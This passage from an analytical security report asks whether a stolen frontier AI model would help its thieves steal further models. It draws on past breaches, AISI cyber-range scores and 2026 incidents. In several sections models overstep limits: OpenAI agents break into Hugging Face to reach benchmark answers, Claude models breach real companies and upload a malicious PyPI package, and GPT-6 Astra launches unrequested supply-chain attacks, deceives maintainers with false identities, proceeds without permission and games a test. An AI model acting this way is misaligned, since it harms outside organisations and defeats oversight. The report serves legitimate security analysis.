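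The case shows that facts about a lab can leak from its suppliers and remain useful to people the original thieves may never have met. The naming format was a very minor secret, but it was still useful because Anthropic apparently had not changed it.

### Why secrets come back to their owners and tools don't

| What intruders took | How long it stayed useful | Did the owner know? | Known use against the same owner |
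|---|---|---|---|
| RSA's token data (2011) | At least two months, until customers replaced tokens | Yes, during the attack | None; used against a customer |
| LastPass's code and encrypted key (2022) | About six weeks | Yes, but it thought the key was safe | Yes |
| Microsoft's emails (2023–24) | At least until early March 2024 | Yes, after about seven weeks | Yes |
| NSA tools, published by the Shadow Brokers (2016–17) | Years, on unpatched machines | Reportedly before EternalBlue came out | None |
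| NSA tools, as used by Buckeye (from 2016) | At least two years | Unclear | None |
| FireEye's testing tools (2020) | Hardly at all | Yes | None |
| Anthropic's naming format, from Mercor (2026) | Until at least 7 April 2026 | Unclear | Reportedly, to find Mythos Preview |

This pattern arises because a stolen password or key is most useful against its owner, while a stolen exploit works on any system with the flaw. There are usually easier targets than the organisation that wrote the exploit. The criminals behind WannaCry wanted ransoms, which they could get from any badly maintained network, so they had no reason to attack the NSA, whose exploit they used.

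This reasoning only partly applies to a stolen model, because the thief may want something that only the lab has, such as the next generation of the model. The lab's suppliers are easier targets that could still provide a way in, as in the SolarWinds hack. The lack of any known attack on the NSA or FireEye with their own tools is therefore better evidence of what those thieves wanted than of what the tools could have done.

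A few famous cases can't show how often one theft leads to another. Thefts with dramatic sequels are more likely to become famous, so these cases probably make stolen secrets look more dangerous than they are on average. But a victim who never notices the first theft can't connect the second to it. Coviello cited a 2011 Verizon study in which 86% of victims learned of their breach from somebody else. It is unclear which of these biases is larger.

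The cases are also hard to apply to AI in practice. If a second theft followed within weeks, as at LastPass, it would more likely result from passwords and documents taken in the first break-in than from the stolen model, which the thief might not have running yet. The lab can end that advantage by replacing every secret the intruder could have seen, if it correctly identifies them. The stolen model would matter more in a theft months later, after the lab had replaced those secrets.

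### A stolen exploit and a stolen model

An exploit relies on a specific flaw, so it stops working on a machine once the owner installs the patch. Patching can be slow enough that WannaCry spread two months after Microsoft released its patch. Still, a thief who holds only exploits will have fewer that work over time, and nothing to replace the ones that stop working.

A model that can find software flaws can find new ones to replace the old. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that Anthropic used Mythos to find a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and that Mozilla used a preview of the model to find and fix 271 flaws in the Firefox browser. According to Constantin's *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026), a US official said that Mythos had also found flaws in classified government systems during an authorised test.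 In each case the people running the model had the owner's permission or the published code, so these results show more about its ability to find flaws than about its chances of breaking into a network whose defenders are watching.

Some invented numbers show how much replacement could matter. Suppose a thief has 20 working exploits, and each month defenders patch a quarter of the flaws that still work. After a year the thief has, on average, less than one left:

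20 × 0.75¹² ≈ 0.6

If the thief has a model that finds five new flaws a month, the stock stays at 20 indefinitely, because patching removes a quarter of those 20, or five, each month.

That second result overestimates how many working flaws the thief would have, because the stolen model does not improve and defenders are searching for the same limited supply of flaws. Mozilla's 271 are already useless against an updated copy of Firefox, even to someone who steals Mythos. If the thief found five flaws in the first month and a fifth fewer each month after that, about four working flaws would remain after a year. A stolen model therefore also loses value over time, but more slowly than a collection of exploits. How much more slowly depends on how fast the findable flaws run out, which the historical cases cannot show because none of the stolen tools could search for flaws.

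The other defences that worked in the past would also work poorly against stolen models. RSA could issue new tokens, but a lab has no way to make a copied model stop working. FireEye's rules recognised particular programs, whereas a model can write a different program for each attack. Using an exploit can reveal it to others, as seems to have happened to the NSA with Buckeye. A victim who detects an attack by a stolen model may learn about one flaw and one piece of code, but the weights stay on the thief's machines, where they can be used to find other flaws.

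A stolen model provides less information about the target than the secrets stolen in earlier cases. The key from LastPass's source code worked on a specific database, and the passwords in Microsoft's emails worked on accounts that the thieves could identify by reading the messages. Unless a lab has trained its model on internal material, the weights contain little about the layout of its network or who has access to its next model. The thief has to learn this some other way, so one who learned it during the first break-in is much better placed to use the model than one who bought the weights from somebody else.

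## How well can current models break into an AI lab's suppliers and systems?

To steal a lab's weights, an outsider may have to get through a supplier's systems, then the lab's office network (email, chat and staff records), and finally the servers that store and run the models, where protection should be strongest. In 2026, AI agents broke into a major supplier without anyone telling them to, and a security startup used agents to get into one lab's office systems. No published test appears to have measured whether an agent could steal a frontier lab's weights.

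### Attacks on a simulated company network

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on "The Last Ones", a cyber range that simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four separate parts. The model has to complete 32 steps, from a first look around to control of the whole network, and can use up to 100 million tokens. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

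Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It completed an average of 22 steps, while the next best model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, completed 16. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 followed within weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported higher scores for GPT-5.5 and for a newer version of Mythos Preview. The last column below, calculated from these results, shows the true success rates compatible with each one at 95% confidence.

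| Model | Reported (2026) | Attacks completed | Compatible success rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | April | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
| Mythos Preview | April | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| GPT-5.5 | April | 2 of 10 | 3–56% |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |

Ten attempts are too few to show which of the two companies had the better model, but the overall improvement is clearer. The newer Mythos Preview also became the first model to complete AISI's second range, which focuses on industrial control systems, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The Decoder reported that by July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Mythos 5 could nearly complete the 32-step attack.

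Attempts are also cheap. A full attempt with Opus 4.6 cost about $85, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which is consistent with the National Cyber Security Centre's figure of £65. If a stronger model cost ten times as much per attempt and completed 3 attempts in 10, a full takeover would cost about $2,800 on average ($850 ÷ 0.3), well within the $10,000 that RAND assumes for a single professional hacker.

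But the range is easier to attack than a real network. The model starts with access, so it doesn't have to break in. There are no defenders watching and no security software, and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, but it could not tell from the test whether the model could attack well-defended ones. Some of a lab's suppliers probably have networks that are small and weakly defended.

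Even mildly alert defenders could make a large difference to an attack with so many steps. Suppose a model completes 60% of its attempts on the undefended range, and a defender then has a 5% chance at each step of noticing the attack and stopping it. The model's success rate would fall to about 12%:

0.6 × 0.95³² ≈ 0.12

The true effect could be smaller, because a model that had to avoid detection might behave more quietly than the models AISI tested, which had no reason to. AISI plans to add active defences to its ranges.

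### What OpenAI's "Critical" rating means

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. The rating comes from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for judging how dangerous a model's skills are and what protection the model needs. According to *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, an article by the software security firm Socket, a model qualifies if it can find and exploit zero-days across hardened systems (those made especially difficult to attack) without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal.

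OpenAI described two of the results behind the rating. Web browsers confine the code on a page so that it can't affect the rest of the computer. Astra built an attack that broke out of this confinement and ran commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a file. It also found several flaws in a hardened operating system and combined them to turn an ordinary user's access into full control of the computer.

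An attacker could use the first skill to take over a lab employee's laptop, and the second to take over a machine where they had only a basic account. Both skills are harder than most of what AISI's range requires, and they worked on the kind of well-maintained software that a lab's staff would use. But a thief would still have to cross a guarded network, find the weights and copy them, and the two results don't show that Astra can do any of that.

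OpenAI assigned the rating itself. Irregular, a security firm that tests models for labs, reported a similar improvement in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Astra discovered and exploited several zero-days that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed, some in widely used software and mobile systems. It still failed most of Irregular's medium and hard challenges, and all of the "elite" ones.

### Attacks through other people's software

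In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that the target gets from somebody else, as in the SolarWinds hack. In September 2026 AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra did this in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models, although nobody had asked it to. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with OpenAI's filters for hacking requests switched off. Socket, citing OpenAI's safety document for the model, adds that Astra invented false identities to deceive the people who maintain free software, and that it sometimes asked for permission and went ahead without getting it.

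AISI was measuring how often Astra would attack without being told to. A thief would tell it to, so it might well succeed more than 29.2% of the time. But simulated maintainers may be easier to fool than real ones.

In an earlier exercise, AISI ran seven models on two cyber ranges, 122 runs in all, and some of the agents acted against real people and organisations outside the test. Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack on real software, which is the one real attempt available for comparison. A security commentator in SecurityBrief UK said it failed because a person spotted the bad code and refused it, and thought it failed only narrowly because the defence depended on one person's attention. A lab relies on many software projects, and some have only one or two volunteers to check new code.

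### The Hugging Face break-in

The most serious known attack by AI agents began when OpenAI tested its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 problems that each require a model to write code exploiting a known software flaw. The models went looking for the answers instead. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, a newsletter article, dates their entry into Hugging Face to 11 July 2026. They reached the live database that held the solutions, and Hugging Face shut them out two days later. The company disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI identified its own models on 21 July.

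Weeks earlier, the models had exploited a flaw in third-party software that supported OpenAI's hacking tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). This is direct evidence that a current model can find a usable flaw in a supplier's product inside a frontier lab. But OpenAI was running the agents in that environment, so they didn't have to break in from outside. Software that supports tests is also likely to be less well guarded than a store of weights.

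Some of the agents' methods were much less sophisticated. Fortune (2026) reported that they set up a base on a system that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the internet, and broke into one account on each of four other online services. OpenAI described only the Hugging Face attack as a compromise of a whole platform. Semafor wrote that the agents broke into at least five companies, apparently counting those four services along with Hugging Face. That count overstates what the agents did, since getting into one customer's account is much easier than getting into the company that runs the service.

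Much of the AI industry downloads models, data and tools from Hugging Face, so an intruder with control of the platform could try to tamper with files that a lab's staff would then run on their own machines. The agents are not known to have tried this, but a thief with the same access would have a good reason to. The attack could fail if the lab checked the files or ran them somewhere isolated.

The models' refusals had been reduced, so they resembled a stolen model whose new owner had removed its safety training. A thief would find the scale of the attack harder to copy. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and investigated the incident, counted about 1,200 agents, of which about 700 joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, 2026). Llama 3.1 70B needs 33 gigabytes of working memory per agent on a long task. At that rate,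 700 agents running at once would need about 23 terabytes, the memory of more than 20 eight-processor servers, not counting the weights. A state could easily provide this and a small criminal group probably could not, although it isn't clear that the attack needed so many agents.

### Claude's break-ins during tests

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. It found that three models had broken into three organisations in six of the runs, the earliest in April. The models were doing exercises for Irregular in which they had to find a hidden piece of data on a fictional company's network. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but an error in setting up the machines gave it to them.

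The most serious case involved a real company with the same name as the fictional one. In four runs, Opus 4.7 got into the real company's systems, collected login details and opened a database with several hundred rows of live data, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026). In another case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library of Python software. PyPI removed the package after about an hour, but by then it had run on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, whose scanner automatically installed new packages to check them. Mythos 5 collected the company's login details from the scanner and used them to get further into the company's network.

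An unreleased research model carried out the remaining break-in. It scanned about 9,000 targets on the internet and got into one company's application, then stopped when it worked out that the system was real (Hamit, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). A thief after one lab's weights can't choose among 9,000 victims, but can start with the weakest of the lab's many suppliers.

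Six runs out of 141,006 is not a success rate, because Anthropic counted every run in which a model could have gone online, whether or not it attacked anyone. The number of victims that noticed is more informative. Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations by the end of July, and neither had detected the intrusion. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the company disclosed a fourth case of a model getting into outside systems without permission in September.

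Claude didn't use any zero-days in the three original cases. Financial Express' *How Anthropic's Claude AI 'gained unauthorised access' to 3 organisations* lists weak passwords, exposed login details, pages that required no login, and SQL injection, in which the attacker types database commands into a form meant for ordinary text. Human hackers have used all of these for decades. The cases therefore show that agents can find and exploit careless security without supervision, which matters if a lab's suppliers are careless. They are weak evidence that stealing a frontier model would help, because a less capable model might have done the same. AISI found that the best open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the frontier.

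### Access to Anthropic's Slack

On 26 October 2026 the Washington Post reported that Cathedral, a security startup a few months old, had got into Anthropic's internal systems. The newspaper based its story on Cathedral's own report, and Anthropic confirmed the main facts. Cathedral was taking part in a programme that pays outsiders to report security flaws in Anthropic's systems. The startup gained access to meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages, including some about Anthropic's most advanced models.

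Cathedral used AI agents, which found a way in within 12 hours after its human researchers had tried for several days without success, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*. This isn't a direct comparison of people and machines, because the target also changed. Anthropic told the newspaper that the researchers had spent those days attacking its own software and only then turned to third-party tools, according to Inc. Russia. The agents got in through flaws in ordinary sales and administration software, which people might also have found. Playtech's *Agenții AI ai unui startup asociat lui Elon Musk ar fi spart* points out that the published details don't show how much of the attack the agents carried out alone.

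Both companies have reasons to give an account that favors themselves. Cathedral sells AI-based security, including to the US government, and an alarming report helps advertise its products. Anthropic says that Cathedral exaggerated the implications for national security and did not disclose everything it had done. It also says that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings for the newspaper, considered them serious and thought Anthropic could have done better.

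OpenAI had a similar break-in in July, according to Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026). Three researchers from Hacktron AI started from OpenAI's public developer forum and reached its internal code repository in under 72 hours. They spent less than $3,000 on AI services and described themselves as three guys with subscriptions to Claude and Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. If the account is right, this was the deeper of the two break-ins, since a lab's code can reveal how its internal systems work. It would also mean that paying customers could get this far with models the labs were selling at the time, even with safeguards in place.

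Hackers can get into a lab's office systems without AI. One read OpenAI's internal messages in 2023, when models were far worse at hacking than they are now. AI seems to have changed how many people could break in and how long it takes them.

### From the office network to the weights

Anthropic says that Cathedral did not reach its source code or model weights. Infobae goes further, reporting that the labs' model security repelled the recent intrusions, but it describes no attempt to get past that security. Cathedral says it kept its access to a minimum, and Hacktron collected a $6,500 reward for its findings. A spy who got as far as either would have carried on, perhaps after months of reading undetected.

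Reading chat messages and meeting transcripts could give a stolen model much of the information it lacks about the lab's network and staff. The thief could then attack particular employees, as the intruder at LastPass did. If Dean's estimate is still roughly right, around 1,000 people at a large lab could interact with the weights, so the thief would have many possible targets.

The last step should nevertheless be much harder than the earlier ones. Sales software has to be open to many employees and outside services, whereas a lab can restrict the systems that hold weights to a few accounts and approved programs, and can watch for anyone copying large files. Those systems are also less likely to have a weak password or an unprotected page. Astra's attacks on hardened software are better evidence about this step than Claude's break-ins are, but they targeted single products in a test where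 nobody was trying to stop them.

Some invented chances show how much the unknown last step matters. Suppose that in a given period an attacker without the stolen model has a 60% chance of getting into a useful supplier, a 30% chance of going on from there to the lab's office network, and a 5% chance of then reaching the weights and getting a copy out. The chance of a theft is

0.6 × 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.9%

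Now suppose the stolen model raises the first two chances to 90% and 60% but doesn't help with the last:

0.9 × 0.6 × 0.05 = 2.7%

This attacker's chance has tripled, which means a theft multiplier of 3, even though the model is useless against the weight store itself. Help with suppliers and office systems can therefore be enough for thefts to compound. But the absolute risk stays low because it can't exceed 5% unless the last step also gets easier.

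A leading state, by contrast, may already have a 90% chance of getting into a supplier and a 60% chance of reaching the office network, since its own hackers have carried out such break-ins for years. A stolen model that is good only at those two steps would leave the state's chance of theft unchanged at 2.7%. To raise it, the model would have to help the state get through the defended systems around the weights, and neither AISI's ranges nor any of the 2026 break-ins tested whether models can do that.

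## What does theft add to what attackers can already rent, copy or download?

A stolen model makes another theft more likely only to the extent that it beats what the thief would have used otherwise. Suppose a group has a 10% chance of stealing a lab's next model without any AI, 16% with the best free model and 20% with a stolen frontier model. The group would have used the free model if it hadn't stolen one, so the theft multiplier is 20 ÷ 16 = 1.25, rather than the 2 that comes from comparing the stolen model with no AI.

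Attackers can already rent access to a lab's model, train a copy on its answers or download a free one. States also have their own hackers and tools. In mid-2026 free models were catching up so fast that a stolen model might have stayed ahead of them for only about five months. That may have begun to change in the autumn.

### Renting access

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding agent to spy on about thirty organisations, in a campaign called GTG-1002. According to *Sovereign by necessity?*, the operators built software to direct the agent and told it the work was defensive security testing. The agent did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work, from finding flaws to sorting the stolen data, and the operators stepped in at only a few decision points. The operators broke into a small number of the targets. The agent also exaggerated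 and invented results, so people had to check its work.

A stolen copy would mainly have given the group privacy. Anthropic detected the campaign in September 2025 because it was running the model, and a group with its own copy has no provider watching it. The group had already got round the model's refusals with a cover story, and a stolen copy would presumably have invented results just as often.

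Privacy should matter even more when the target is the lab itself, since a hacker who plans an attack on Anthropic with Claude is sending the plan to Anthropic. But monitoring may not stop the attack. If Hacktron's account is right, its researchers used OpenAI's Codex, along with Claude, to reach OpenAI's internal code. A spy could also avoid the target's monitoring by renting a competitor's model.

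Attackers can also lose rented access. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce required Anthropic to get a licence before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. The company couldn't quickly tell foreign users from domestic ones, so it switched the models off for everyone, which would not have stopped a stolen copy from running.

### Training a copy on a model's answers

Attackers can use distillation to get a model of their own without breaking in. In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale. According to the agencies' *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the companies have extracted billions of tokens with millions of requests since at least late 2024, often through resellers known as "transfer stations" that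 get around the labs' regional restrictions. The agencies say Moonshot AI took a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

The agencies' list of skills for Moonshot includes software engineering and mathematics, and their list for DeepSeek includes legal work and writing, but neither includes hacking. A likely reason is that hosted models refuse or filter many hacking requests, so a company that collects their answers gets few examples of hacking. Kimi K3 turned out to be weak at writing exploits, and a headline in The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain this.

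But the agencies also accuse Z.ai of distilling billions of tokens from GPT-5.5, and in August the company released GLM-5.3, which is much better at hacking than its previous model. A company that uses distillation can evidently still build a model that can hack, though it may have to train that skill itself.

A thief with the weights could distil the hacking skills directly. Once the thief had removed its refusals, the stolen model would answer any number of requests. The thief could also see its probabilities for every possible next token, which teach a student model more than the text alone. The agencies advise labs to subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, but this wouldn't work against a stolen copy. A state with its own AI developers could pass the skills on to its next model and keep benefiting from the theft after the stolen model was out of date.

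### Downloading a free model

In July 2026 AISI published its first comparison of open and closed models' hacking skills. It found that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks that each test a particular skill, and the seven-month figure comes from simulated networks, where the model has to carry out a long attack. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks, but a long attack is closer to what a thief of model weights would have to do.

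Moonshot released Kimi K3 the same month. AISI tested it with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), partly on ExploitBench, a set of 41 flaws in the component of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. The model is told about a flaw and has to turn it into a working attack. According to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 24%. But K3 never ran code of its choice on the target, which the best closed models managed for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. In the 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the leading American models. K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts.

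The assessment is limited because K3's overall cyber rating is based on ExploitBench alone and the simulated network has no defenders. The testers also switched off the safeguards around the American models, so the results overstate what an ordinary customer could do with them. But a stolen copy has no such safeguards either, which makes this the right comparison for theft. In July 2026, stealing one of the best closed models would have given a thief a large advantage over anyone using the best free one, at least in writing exploits.

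The advantage soon shrank. Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 produced working exploits in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos (*Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, The Straits Times). In Irregular's tests, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result the firm had seen from an open model. GPT-6 Astra had completed 9 of 10 in a separate assessment, but the two sets of attacks were not identical.

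| Open-weight model | Basis of the comparison | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | AISI's short tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI's simulated networks | Almost 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI's short tasks | 5 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Estimate by CAISI's parent agency, NIST | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI's index of hacking skills | 6–7 months |

The last figure comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI puts the average lag on its index of general ability at four months since January 2026, so on its measures free models are further behind in hacking than overall.

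Free models may be at least as good as closed ones at finding routine flaws. A Security, an Israeli firm that sells AI hacking tests, planted flaws in web applications and had seven models look for them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in every run, more than any of the five closed models. The firm tested no Anthropic model, so the result doesn't show how Mythos would compare. But a criminal who breaks into badly built websites has little reason to steal weights. The reporters Ding and Anderson write that, according to the security firm CrowdStrike, hackers used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries.

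Attackers also need to do little to prepare free models for misuse. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests at Anthropic. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, GLM-5.3's developer, and has an interest in making this point, but Irregular also reported that the model refused none of the offensive tasks Irregular gave it.

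### What it costs to run a stolen model

At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Someone who stole Opus 4.6 wouldn't pay Anthropic's prices, but would have to buy or rent hardware and would probably use it less efficiently than Anthropic does.

Kimi K3 gives an idea of the hardware. Its weights take up 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, so a stolen model of that size would need two servers with eight H200 processors each. That leaves about 0.64 terabytes of working memory, enough for about 20 agents at the 33 gigabytes each that Llama 3.1 70B needs for a long task. Suppose each processor rents for $3 an hour and each agent takes a day to finish a task. A month then costs

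16 processors × $3 × 24 hours × 30 days = $34,560

and the agents finish about 600 tasks, at roughly $58 each.

The criminal syndicate RAND describes, with $1 million, could keep this up for more than two years. The individual professional hacker it describes, with $10,000, would run out of money in nine days. Neither could match the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face.

Price also favours free models. One run with Opus 4.6 costs as much as about 71 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so a stolen model has to be far better to be worth the expense. But extra attempts help only if the cheaper model can sometimes complete every necessary step. In AISI's tests, V4-Pro didn't get as far through the network as Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was already seven months old and had never been the best model at hacking, even when it was new.

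### How long a stolen model stays ahead

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. On 14 August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to strengthen safety and security, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). If Anthropic is right that GLM-5.3 is almost as good as Mythos Preview at writing exploits, someone who stole Mythos Preview on the day it was announced would have had it for 143 days before anyone could download a comparable model.

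The other estimates differ on whether GLM-5.3 had caught up. NIST's estimate of a four-month lag would put it level with the closed models of late April, when Mythos Preview was already out. Epoch's estimate of six to seven months would put it level with those of January or February, before Mythos Preview, so the thief would still have been ahead.

A lead of five months is short compared with the year that RAND gives a typical operation by a state-sponsored group. Take the group with a 16% chance using a free model and 20% using a stolen one. If a free model catches up five months into a year-long operation, the group's average chance without the first theft is

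(5 × 16% + 7 × 20%) ÷ 12 ≈ 18.3%

The theft multiplier falls from 1.25 to 20 ÷ 18.3, or about 1.09. The lower figure is probably an underestimate, because the early months of an operation can matter most. Five months may be enough to find a flaw in a supplier's software and plant hidden access that keeps working after everyone else has a comparable model.

A lag of the same number of months can also mean a bigger difference in skill than it used to. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi estimated a general lag of at least four months and probably six. That was shorter than before, but he added that "the months are denser now". Only about two months separated Opus 4.6 from Mythos Preview, which was much stronger at hacking. AISI warned that its July estimate could not be used to predict whether open models would make the same jump.

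### Chinese developers hold back

Most of the strongest free models come from China, and in autumn 2026 several Chinese companies began to limit the hacking skills they gave away. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced these skills in its Hy4 model, and Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights.

Moonshot removed hacking data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. On the company's own test of finding and exploiting flaws, the model scored 81.0%, against 90.5% for an unrestricted version, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*. The restricted model failed twice as often as the unrestricted one but still beat its predecessor. Nobody outside Moonshot has verified the scores. The company says it aims not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Under that policy it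 could still publish a model as good at hacking as the best closed ones, so free models could still catch up.

The Chinese government may go further. On 16 October it proposed adding 40 technologies to its export-control list, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). It would ban exports of 14 outright and require licences for the rest. The draft would ban the export of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that use AI to find software flaws. It would also require licences to export the weights of models that have at least two trillion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), took at least 10²⁶ calculations to train, or rank among the world's top ten. Only four Chinese models released since mid-2024 have that many parameters, and none is thought to have reached the training threshold, but the top-ten rule could cover smaller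 models. Public consultation ran until 15 November, according to Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (2026).

China's draft AI export curbs have large exceptions. They would not cover technology that is already public, and open-source projects could get automatic licences, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. ChinaTalk says companies have a reason to release their biggest models before the rules become final. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 will stay available whatever happens, so attackers will still have free models at least as good at hacking as today's.

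Free models could stop improving, however. If GLM-5.3 remained the best free hacking model and closed models kept advancing, the lag NIST reported would grow from about four months to about 16 by the end of August 2027. A model stolen then could keep its advantage throughout a year-long operation, and the five-month limit in the Mythos Preview example would no longer apply.

### Unreleased and restricted models

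Theft adds the most when outsiders have no other way to use the model. If anyone can pay to use a model, a thief gains privacy, freedom from filters and protection against being cut off. If the lab keeps the model to itself, the thief also gains all of the model's skills, since outsiders can't rent it or train a copy on its answers.

The thief also gets more time before a free competitor comes out. If Mythos Preview had existed for two months before Anthropic announced it, which is a guess, someone who stole it at the start would have had more than six months before GLM-5.3 came out, compared with nearly five from the announcement. Keeping a model internal may also delay free competitors if Chinese developers depend on distillation as heavily as the US agencies claim, because they can't learn much from a model they can't query.

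Labs are also most likely to restrict the models that are best at hacking. In November 2026 Anthropic still hadn't put Mythos Preview on general release. OpenAI added filters for hacking requests to GPT-6 Astra, but AISI tested the model without them, so the version it tested is closer to what a thief would have than to what a customer can buy.

Restricting access to a model therefore makes its weights more valuable to steal, so a lab shouldn't worry less about securing a model just because few people can use it. The added value to thieves is a poor argument for releasing the model, because a release without safeguards immediately gives every attacker the same capabilities.

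### Which attackers gain most

| Attacker | What it could use instead | Gain from stealing a model on general sale | Gain from stealing an internal or restricted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone hacker | Subscriptions and free models | Very small | Small |
| Criminal syndicate | Mostly free models | Small | Moderate |
| State with skilled hackers but no frontier developer | Its own hackers, free and rented models | Small to moderate | Large |
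| China | Its own hackers and its companies' models | Small | Moderate, possibly large against hardened systems |

These ratings are judgements, since nobody has measured how much a stolen model would help any of these groups. A lone hacker gains little from even an excellent model, because renting two servers to run it would use up the hacker's money in days. A syndicate can afford to run the model and may gain a lot from it in its ordinary crimes. It gains less when stealing from a lab, because it also needs the skill to move through a guarded network and get a large file out.

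A state with capable hackers and data centres but no leading AI company has the most to gain from theft. Russia is the obvious example. The group behind the SolarWinds hack has shown it can get into well-defended companies through their suppliers, and a restricted American model would give it skills it couldn't buy or download. Russia would gain even more if Beijing's export limits stopped free models from improving.

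China can do more without theft. It has its own stock of software flaws to exploit, and its government could presumably get full-strength versions of models that Chinese companies publish only in weakened form. GTG-1002, a Chinese state-sponsored group, still found a rented American model worth using, although the provider could see what it did. But *Sovereign by necessity?* notes that AI-run campaigns so far have relied on familiar weaknesses, such as unpatched systems and default passwords, which China's human hackers can already exploit. A stolen model would be of much help to China only if it worked against a lab's hardened systems.

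## Can a lab's newer model cancel the advantage of a stolen older one?

Suppose a thief steals generation n of a lab's models. The lab still has n, and within months it will have n+1, which is better at hacking. The thief and the lab can both search the same software for flaws. If the lab finds them and gets them fixed first, the stolen model has little left to find, even if it is far better than any free model.

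Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists the security risk that someone could misappropriate the company's models, or other models, to attack Anthropic's own systems. It also lists the older risk of weight theft but doesn't connect the two.

### The lab's head start

To cancel the thief's advantage, the lab only has to fix the flaws that the thief can find with the stolen model. The lab had that model before anyone could steal it, so it may have finished searching before the thief starts. It also has the source code of its own systems, while a thief may have to probe them from outside. And because a model doesn't find the same flaws every time it searches, the lab can use its far greater computing power to run more searches and find more of them.

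Suppose n has a 2% chance of finding a particular flaw in each search. After ten searches, the thief has an 18% chance of having found it (1 − 0.98¹⁰). A lab that also searched ten times would have an 82% chance of having missed it. The chance that the thief finds the flaw and the lab doesn't is

0.18 × 0.82 ≈ 15%

If the lab searches 200 times, its chance of missing the flaw falls below 2%, and the chance that only the thief finds it falls to about 0.3%.

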